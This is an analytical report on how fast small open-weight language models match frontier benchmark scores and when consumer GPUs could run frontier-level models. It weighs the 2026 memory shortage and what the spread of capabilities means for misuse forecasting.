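Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compares models on the April version. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, matching GPT-5 at medium effort, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, matching GPT-5 at low effort. The top models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, scored 57. Google's previous generation, Gemma 3, scored 10, though it had no reasoning mode.

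GPT-5 came out in August 2025, eight months before this comparison, so the result fits Epoch AI's range of 6 to 12 months. It doesn't fully match the August 2025 frontier, because GPT-5 also had a high-effort setting. If an earlier model had already reached 42, the lag would be longer than eight months.

In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. This matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and was one point below two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Artificial Analysis (2026) had launched version 4.1.1 of the index eight days before the release, with Claude Opus 5 leading at 63. If the 52 comes from that version, the best model for one graphics card was 11 points behind the leader.

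The difference between April's 42 and August's 52 does not mean that small models gained ten points. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives the same model only 20 on version 5.0.2, but that version uses harder tests, so the lower score is not evidence that small models got worse. The median for open models of similar size on that version is 11.

For comparing small models across the year, the company's Progress Index is more useful, because it combines results from many tests into one statistical estimate of ability. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* lists these scores:

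| Model | Parameters | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, highest effort | 27 billion | 303 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 263 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 27 billion | 262 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 254 |

Qwen3.8 27B is therefore well ahead of Gemma 4 31B on a common scale, and it is ahead even with reasoning switched off.

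Owners of a single card may get slightly worse results than these. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8 27B through Alibaba's online service, while a card owner has to use a compressed version. A good 4-bit compression method usually reduces performance only a little.

Long generation times are harder to avoid. Qwen3.5 27B generated 98 million tokens to complete the April tests, and Gemma 4 31B generated 39 million. At 50 tokens a second, a card producing one answer at a time would take 23 days to complete the tests with Qwen and nine days with Gemma. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.5 27B used 25 million tokens and scored 37 instead of 42. That mode may be the better choice for someone waiting for each answer.

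### Open-weight models of any size

The lag until somebody publishes comparable open weights is shorter. In a study of January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. But running those weights may require a server. Kimi K2.6, which had the highest score among the open models Epoch AI listed, is far too large for a gaming card.

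The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier had not been significantly better. It tested significance by resampling the benchmark results and recalculating the scores. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch AI counted it as having caught up.

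That rule is lenient. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be actually higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Epoch AI's scores allow a rough comparison with models that fit on one graphics card. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 in February 2026. At 4 bits, a model of that size takes about 21 GB, so it would fit on an RTX 5090. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so by the stricter rule Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind the frontier. The average for open models of any size is six months. The uncertainty is large because Qwen 3.5 Flash's 90% interval runs from 141 to 151, which includes GPT-5's score of 150.

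Artificial Analysis's April scores show the same two steps. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored 6 points below the leaders, and Qwen3.5 27B, which fits on a single card, scored 9 points below GLM-5.1. The gap between the frontier and a single card was therefore due more to model size than to whether developers had published their weights.

### Why small models catch up

Epoch AI names three causes: open-weight developers have scaled up their models about as fast as closed developers have, distillation has worked well, and newer graphics cards can hold larger models. The newer cards have probably contributed least. The memory of NVIDIA's top gaming card grew only from 24 GB on the RTX 3090 to 32 GB on the RTX 5090, two generations later, and Qwen3.8 27B runs on either. Nearly all the improvement in what an RTX 3090 can run has come from better models.

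In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The small model can learn from many worked solutions instead of having to discover a method by itself. The effect is clearest when the number of weights stays the same. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released a version of Qwen 32B trained on answers from its large reasoning model R1, which scored 62%. The score on the Artificial Analysis index rose from 26 to 41, with no increase in the memory needed for the weights.

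The MMLU-Pro score rose much less, from 70% to 74%, plausibly because the model learns from R1's answers how to work through problems, which helps less when a question depends on remembering a fact.

A small model can outscore its teacher. According to Microsoft's technical report on Phi 4, which has 15 billion parameters, GPT-4o generated much of the model's synthetic training data. Phi 4 scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024, compared with 49% for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Microsoft therefore argues that its methods of preparing data go beyond distillation. Phi 4 also beat Qwen2.5 32B, which was three months older and had over twice as many parameters.

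*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that distillation is the main reason running a model of fixed quality keeps getting cheaper. Its author admits to having no experience training language models, so the argument is a hypothesis. If it is right, small models depend on progress at the frontier, so they would keep improving for some time after the largest models stopped, but not indefinitely.

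### How fast the required number of parameters falls

The lag measures how long a small model takes to catch up, but not how much smaller it is than the model it matches. *Densing Law of LLMs*, a 2024 paper from researchers at Tsinghua University, gives the best-known estimate of this size difference. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, divided by the number the model has. A 5-billion-parameter model that performs like a 10-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

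By one estimate, the highest density doubles about every three months. The number of parameters needed for a fixed score would then halve in the same time, falling by a factor of 16 in a year.

Some of the 2026 results agree with this. In April's index, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B scored 30, and Gemma 4 26B A4B, released about eight months later, scored 31 with roughly a ninth of the weights. At that rate, the number of weights needed for a given score halves every two and a half to three months. But it is easy to choose a pair that exaggerates the rate. If a smaller model could already have reached 30 in July 2025, the true rate was slower.

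The rate also depends heavily on the benchmark. In Epoch AI's list, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61.1% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, nearly the same as the distilled Qwen 32B in January. By that measure, the number of parameters needed fell by a factor of eight in just over six months. On MMLU-Pro, however, Hunyuan 4B scored 51.9%, less than a 14-billion-parameter Phi 3 model from April 2024.

Evidence from prices points to slower progress. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware and competition between providers. After allowing for both, they estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given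 score halves about every seven and a half months.

The two rates can both be right because the faster one measures parameters and the other measures computation. A reasoning model can match a larger one by writing many more tokens, which saves memory but not necessarily computation. The faster rate is the relevant one for someone with a single graphics card, since the number of parameters determines whether the model fits, but part of that improvement comes with longer waits for answers.

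The faster rate is unlikely to continue for long. At a factor of 16 a year, a model equal to Qwen3.8 27B would need 1.7 billion parameters after one year and about 100 million after two. A model that small may still hold methods of reasoning, but it has very little room for facts.

The lag is much longer on questions of factual knowledge than the overall index suggests, because extra reasoning can't recover a fact that the weights don't contain. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45 on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and hallucination. GPT-5 scored −10 at both medium and low effort, and the 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 scored −30.

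### Are small models tuned to the tests?

Developers can train a model on problems that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI considers small open models especially likely to benefit from this, and warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its figures. The 12.4-month lag on LM Arena is consistent with that, since users there ask their own questions. But those users also reward style and factual knowledge, and small models may be weaker at those, which could also explain the lag.

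Private benchmarks, which developers can't see, provide stronger evidence. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on them than closed models, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public benchmarks. This finding covers open models in general, so it suggests a problem with the small ones but doesn't measure it.

The same doubt applies to studies of larger open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests. Yet the researchers prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software around it and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for real work.

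However, large models don't always do better on agentic tests, where critics expect small models to be weakest. In April, Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Agentic Index, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. Gemma 4 31B solved 36% of the tasks in TerminalBench Hard, which tests work on a computer's command line, and GPT-5 at low effort solved 27%. Both comparisons use GPT-5 at reduced settings, though, and its successors were well ahead by then.

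Qwen3.8 27B's results are more mixed. Artificial Analysis reports that it solved 79.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, but 5.6% in version 4.1 and 0.5% in a version for scientific research. The model could have been tuned to the older test, or the newer tests could be much harder. Telling which would require a frontier model's scores on the same versions.

Old benchmarks can also make the lag look short, even when models haven't been tuned for them. Once frontier models are near the top of a test, their scores have almost no room to rise, so small models' scores catch up even if the gap on harder work is still growing. Qwen3.8 27B scored 90.5% on GPQA Diamond, more than the 85% that Epoch AI lists for GPT-5. Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond in 2025 partly because models had not yet reached its ceiling, and repeating the study now would require a harder test.

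## Forecasting when frontier-scale models can be run widely

Small models keep matching the scores of earlier frontier models, so a forecast has to specify whether a smaller model with the same scores counts. It also has to specify who should be able to run the model and on what hardware. Depending on these choices, wide availability is either already here or decades away.

### Four meanings of "widely available"

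Most people use frontier models through a service. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines, so the user needs only an account and a way to pay. In this sense, many of the best models are already widely available.

Someone who wants more control can run a model on rented servers if its developer has published the weights. Kimi K2.6, with about 1 trillion weights, takes up around 600 GB at 4 bits. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory and would rent for $16 an hour at Erdil's assumed price of $2 an hour per GPU, though current rents may be higher.

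An organisation can also buy its own server. TechCentral (2026), a South African technology news site, puts the price of a high-end accelerator at around $40,000, so eight would cost $320,000, not counting the rest of the server, electricity and staff. For the same money, the organisation could rent eight H100s, at $16 an hour in total, continuously for more than two years.

The strictest meaning is that the model runs on one consumer device, such as a PC with a gaming card.

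| Meaning | What the user needs | Hardware for a 600 GB model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought through a service | an account | the provider's servers | the provider |
| Run on rented servers | the weights and about $16 an hour | eight H100s | the rental company |
| Run on an organisation's own server | the weights and at least $320,000 | eight high-end accelerators | the organisation |
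| Run on one consumer device | the weights and a few thousand dollars | no gaming card is large enough | only the owner |

The weights of an open-weight model like Kimi K2.6 are already available, so all that is missing is a consumer device that can run it. A closed model is available only through the services its developer chooses, whatever hardware people own, unless the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

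### The same size or the same performance

A forecast for consumer devices can be about when they will run a model as large as today's frontier models or when they will run a smaller model that performs as well. The two dates are very different.

Running the full-size model depends almost entirely on memory. NVIDIA's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB in January 2025, an increase of about 7% a year. At that rate, gaming cards would reach 600 GB in about 43 years.

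Desktop computers with one shared pool of memory have come much closer. Apple's M3 Ultra with 512 GB had 15% less memory than Kimi K2.6 needs. But Tom's Hardware's *The rise of local agentic computing faces a brutal reality* (2026) reports that Apple has withdrawn that version and raised the price of the 256 GB option.

Matching today's performance with a smaller model is much easier, and Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 12 months measures this.

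### A simple forecast

The time until a consumer device can match a given model depends on how far apart the two are now and how quickly the gap closes:

years = ln(memory needed now ÷ memory affordable now) ÷ ln(yearly shrinkage in size × yearly growth in affordable memory)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and affordable memory is the amount a buyer can get in one device for a fixed budget. Kimi K2.6 needs 600 GB and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so the model is 18.75 times too large. If the size needed for the same performance falls to a third each year while affordable memory stays flat, an equally capable model will be 6.25 times too large after one year and 2.1 times too large after two, and will fit after 2.7 years.

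The next table also applies the formula to a desktop with 160 GB of usable memory, which new AMD machines offer, and to Kimi K3, which needs about 1,400 GB.

| Assumptions | 600 GB model, 32 GB card | 600 GB model, 160 GB desktop | 1,400 GB model, 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size falls threefold a year, memory flat | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 3.4 years |
| Size falls tenfold a year, memory flat | 1.3 years | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |
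| Size falls threefold a year, memory halves | 7.2 years | 3.3 years | 9.3 years |
| Size stays the same, memory grows 7% a year | 43 years | 20 years | 56 years |

These are illustrations rather than predictions, because the formula assumes that both rates stay constant and leaves out the KV cache and how fast the model would run. If the amount of memory people can afford falls faster than models shrink, the model never fits.

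An error in the yearly rates matters more than an error in the starting size. Doubling the memory requirement adds only 0.6 years in the first case and 1.7 in the third. The threefold rate is uncertain. It resembles Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, which is based on the cost of running benchmarks, not on the memory a model takes up. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, their 90% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 6.75 times a year. Using those values as shrinkage rates in the formula gives 6.8 and 1.5 years.

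GPT-4 allows a rough test of the formula against the past. It is the only frontier model whose size Epoch AI lists in its study of gaming cards, at an unconfirmed 1.8 trillion weights. The June 2023 version scored 31% on GPQA Diamond and 1,275 on LM Arena. A year later, Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% and 1,286, and its 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB card. At 5 bits per weight, GPT-4 would need 1,125 GB, 47 times the card's memory. The formula would have predicted a wait of 3.5 years if models shrink threefold a year, or 1.7 years if they shrink tenfold.

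The formula predicted slower shrinkage than occurred here, probably because GPT-4 was much larger than it had to be for those scores. Shrinkage rates usually compare the smallest models that reach a score at different dates, while the formula starts from the size of an actual frontier model, which may be larger than necessary. If Kimi K2.6 is also larger than its scores require, a smaller model could match it sooner than the table suggests. However, this is only one example, GPT-4's size is uncertain, and two benchmarks don't show that Gemma could replace GPT-4 in every use.

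### What the transistor shortcut predicts

The shortcut of one transistor per weight also gives a date for when a gaming card could run a model with 1 trillion weights. The model would need 10.9 times as many transistors as an RTX 5090, which has about 92 billion. If transistor counts double every two years, a gaming card would have that many in about seven years.

The shortcut's seven-year forecast is very close to the 7.2 years in the table, but only by coincidence. It is based on steadily growing chips and a model that never shrinks, while the formula's forecast is based on a shrinking model and memory that becomes less affordable. If the shortcut also allowed the number of weights to fall threefold a year, its forecast would drop to less than two years.

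The shortcut also ignores precision and the separate memory beside the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5000 workstation card uses the same GPU chip as the RTX 5090, with some circuits switched off. But it has 48 GB of memory instead of 32. If models shrink threefold each year, a 600 GB model would take 2.3 years to fit on the RTX Pro 5000 and 2.7 to fit on the RTX 5090, even though the two chips have the same number of transistors.

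A GPU's memory can also shrink while its processor's transistor count stays the same. NVIDIA is reportedly considering stacks of 8 memory layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra GPU because high-bandwidth memory is scarce. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), a Chinese news report, calculates that the same number of memory chips would supply 50% more GPUs, but each would have about a third less memory and so could hold only about two-thirds as many weights.

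Price is missing from the shortcut too, and in 2026 that was the most serious omission.

### The memory shortage of 2026

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make about 90% of the world's DRAM, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). All three have moved production towards more profitable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for data centres. HBM uses the same silicon wafers as ordinary memory, so less capacity remains for PCs and graphics cards. Engadget reports a projection that AI data centres will consume roughly 70% of the year's DRAM.

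Contract prices for DRAM, which large buyers negotiate with the manufacturers, rose by a record 90% to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the market research firm TrendForce. IT之家 reports later increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with about 20% expected in the fourth. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) cites a lower TrendForce forecast of 10% to 15% for the fourth quarter. Together, these increases would make DRAM five to six times as expensive at the end of the year as at the start.

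Shoppers saw similar increases. TechCentral reported in May that 32 GB of PC memory cost as much as $530, up from under $90 a year earlier. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices will have risen by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026, a smaller increase over a longer period. The estimates probably cover different kinds of memory or sale, so none of them gives an exact rate for the formula.

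In February, NVIDIA raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 without changing its specifications. That is an increase from $31 to $37 per gigabyte of its 128 GB, much less than the rise in DRAM prices. The RTX 5090 became far more expensive:

| Date | Price of an RTX 5090 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $1,999 | NVIDIA's suggested price |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | a low-cost model |
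| June 2026 | $4,299 | median price |
| start of September 2026 | $4,999 | cheapest new card |
| late November 2026 | $6,500 | Black Friday offer |

The September prices come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and the November price comes from TechRadar's *Black Friday 2026 graphics card deals* (2026). Within two weeks of the $4,999 listing, ordinary online stock had almost disappeared, and third-party sellers were asking between about $6,400 and $9,500. Tom's Hardware attributes the demand to AI because the card is still attractive for building AI servers at $5,000.

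Engadget writes that the card sells for "$4,920 above the $1,999 suggested price", which literally means $6,919, or about 3.5 times the suggested price. The writer may have meant that the card costs $4,920 in total, about 2.5 times the suggested price, but the literal reading fits the November price better.

Between September 2025 and September 2026, the amount of RTX 5090 memory that a fixed sum could buy fell by 55%. The table's third case, in which affordable memory halves every year, is slightly milder than this. If affordable memory kept falling by 55% a year while models shrank threefold a year, the wait for a 600 GB model would be almost ten years. But prices may already be falling. Hardwareluxx's *GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) found that German prices on 30 November were 10% to 19% below their two-week peak, although the cheapest card still cost €7,176.

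### New machines with 128 to 192 GB

Manufacturers introduced consumer machines with more memory even as memory became more expensive. NVIDIA's RTX Spark has 128 GB. AMD's Gorgon Halo processors support up to 192 GB, of which the graphics processor can use 160 GB. AMD says the top version is the first PC processor of its type that can run a language model with 300 billion parameters.

At 4.9 bits per weight, the average for common 4-bit files, 300 billion weights take up 184 GB, which is too much to fit in memory. At 4.25 bits they take up 159 GB, leaving almost nothing for the KV cache. A buyer would need a more strongly compressed version or a somewhat smaller model.

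Speed is another limit. Gorgon Halo reads its memory at no more than 256 GB/s, and testers measured about 212 GB/s on the previous generation, which has the same memory connection. A dense model that filled the 160 GB could produce at most 1.6 tokens a second. Mixture-of-experts models suit such machines much better. At 4.25 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would take up 151 GB but read only about 7 GB per token, so it could produce at most about 37 tokens a second.

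The formula gives 1.2 years for a 600 GB model to shrink to 160 GB at a threefold yearly rate. The smaller model could still be too slow if it were dense, so for these machines the number of active weights matters as much as the total.

### How long memory could stay expensive

The manufacturers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive told investors that supply would be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. SK Group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects production to lag 20% behind demand until at least 2030. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters.

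TrendForce is more optimistic for buyers. In its main scenario, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (2026), memory prices level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028. If data centre demand weakens more than expected, prices could start falling in the last quarter of 2027. New factories should also come online by 2028.

Both memory makers and their customers have interests that could bias their forecasts. Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, and Acer's chief executive has accused them of exaggerating it to protect their margins. Acer makes PCs, so it would benefit from lower memory prices. TrendForce has no such obvious interest, but its forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was still too low. It predicted a price increase of 58% to 63%, and the increase reported later was 80%.

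TechRadar's *Memory prices could start to fall in 2028* reports that GF Securities, an investment firm, expects DRAM contract prices to peak at $16 per gigabyte in 2027 and fall to $8 in 2028, with a range of 25% to 75% for the fall. At those prices, the ordinary DRAM for a 600 GB model would cost $9,600 in 2027 and $4,800 in 2028, excluding the processor, the rest of the machine and the seller's margin. HBM would cost more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for the next generation of HBM, or $14,400 to $26,400 for 600 GB.

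A temporary memory shortage would have little effect on the wait for a smaller model with the same performance. EconoTimes reports quarterly forecasts from TrendForce that add up to a memory price increase of 8% to 31% over 2027. If the amount of memory a buyer can afford falls accordingly that year, doubles in 2028 as prices halve, and then stays flat, while models shrink threefold a year, a 600 GB model would fit on a card priced like today's 32 GB card in 2.1 to 2.3 years. That is slightly sooner than the 2.7 years with flat prices, because the 2028 price drop outweighs the 2027 increase.

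This calculation assumes that if memory became cheaper, NVIDIA would put more of it on gaming cards. NVIDIA could instead keep selling 32 GB cards at a lower price, which would help people who can't afford one now but wouldn't let larger models fit.

### The case for a fast spread

The strongest evidence for a fast spread is the record of small models, which includes matching GPT-4's scores after one year. Prices for online services have also fallen quickly. Gundlach and colleagues used benchmark results and old price lists to calculate the cost of running each benchmark with each model, including the tokens used for reasoning. They estimated how that cost changed over time for models with equal scores.

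Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on a mathematics test. Prices fell fastest for the most demanding scores, dropping 31-fold a year in the highest GPQA Diamond group compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. The estimated fall for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but the data were so sparse that the confidence interval includes a price increase.

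Open-weight models made up much of the low-cost and medium-cost market, so an organisation that doesn't need the highest scores can often use a model it is allowed to run on its own hardware.

Hardwired chips such as HC1 could avoid the memory shortage altogether, but HC1 holds only 8 billion weights, and AMD hasn't announced a larger version. Cheaper ordinary memory seems more likely to help in the next few years. Some experts quoted in the South Korean press expect a flood of new supply in 2029.

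### The case for a slow spread

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching a fixed score fell. If a task costs $1 with today's frontier model, then a year from now the same quality might cost 10 to 20 cents, but the new frontier model could cost $3 to $18.

Both trends can continue at once because newer models use much more computation to reach higher scores. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, that score costs ten times what the earlier one did. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement over time was associated with higher spending per run. The effect was much smaller on mathematics and programming.

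Gundlach and colleagues estimate frontier costs from only seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. Their price data end in November 2025, before the steepest increases in memory prices, so the cost of reaching a fixed score may have fallen more slowly since then. They warn that if the trends continue, access to the best models could concentrate among users and organisations with large budgets.

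Longer reasoning is a particular problem for home users, who can't spread the cost of a card over many people. A $6,500 RTX 5090 that produced 50 tokens a second continuously for three years would cost $1.37 per million tokens, not counting electricity. At two hours of use a day, it would cost about $16.50 per million. Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens for the much larger Llama 3 70B in 2024, because its servers could batch many users' requests. People may still prefer a local model for privacy or independence, but it won't be cheaper for most of them.

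Mixture-of-experts models, which save a lot of computation on large servers, may also lose some of their advantage at small scale. Among the open models that Gundlach and colleagues compared, dense ones were the most cost-efficient at the lowest levels of accuracy. They suggest that experts need a minimum size to be useful and that choosing between them adds overhead. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

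Data centres can also outbid consumers for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will account for 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending grows by 50% between those years. On those figures, their spending on memory would more than double and their spending on everything else would fall by 9%. Makers of gaming cards and desktops have to compete with the cloud companies for the same production capacity.

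The size of the leading closed models is another reason for caution, since nobody outside the companies can rule out a model with 10 trillion weights. Such a model would need ten times as much memory as Kimi K2.6, which would add 2.1 years to the wait at a threefold yearly rate, or 5.7 years if affordable memory also halved each year. But the GPT-4 example suggests that these estimates could be too long, since a very large model may use its weights inefficiently.

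### Why forecasters of misuse care

Anyone trying to predict the misuse of AI needs to know how soon capabilities that only a few companies have today will reach everyone else. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper computation: more people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and the same budget buys better performance (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already made this distinction for reductions in the data that training needs.

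Pilz and colleagues apply it to the cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The access effect let many more people train such a classifier, while the performance effect let companies with large budgets train much better models.

As a result, a dangerous capability would probably appear first in the models of the largest developers and spread to others later. Governments and companies could use the time in between to prepare, for instance by using the better models to find and fix security holes before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. The formula for consumer hardware gives a rough estimate of how long the capability would take to reach people who can spend only a few thousand dollars.

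Published weights can greatly shorten the delay. People who download a model pay only for the hardware to run it, not for its training. Someone planning misuse also doesn't need to wait until the model fits on a gaming card, because eight H100s at $16 an hour can run Kimi K2.6. The release of the weights matters more to them than the price of an RTX 5090. Consumer devices matter mainly because their owners don't need a rental company, which could notice the misuse and end the contract.

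A provider that offers a model as a service has more control over it than a developer that publishes the weights. The provider can refuse requests, block accounts and add safeguards after launch, but the developer can't take published weights back. Pilz and colleagues therefore argue that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before deciding how to release them.

Having the better model may not be enough for defence in every field. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxic agent, even if the agent's designer used a weaker model. In such cases they want governments to act before the capability spreads, because better models might not be able to undo the damage.
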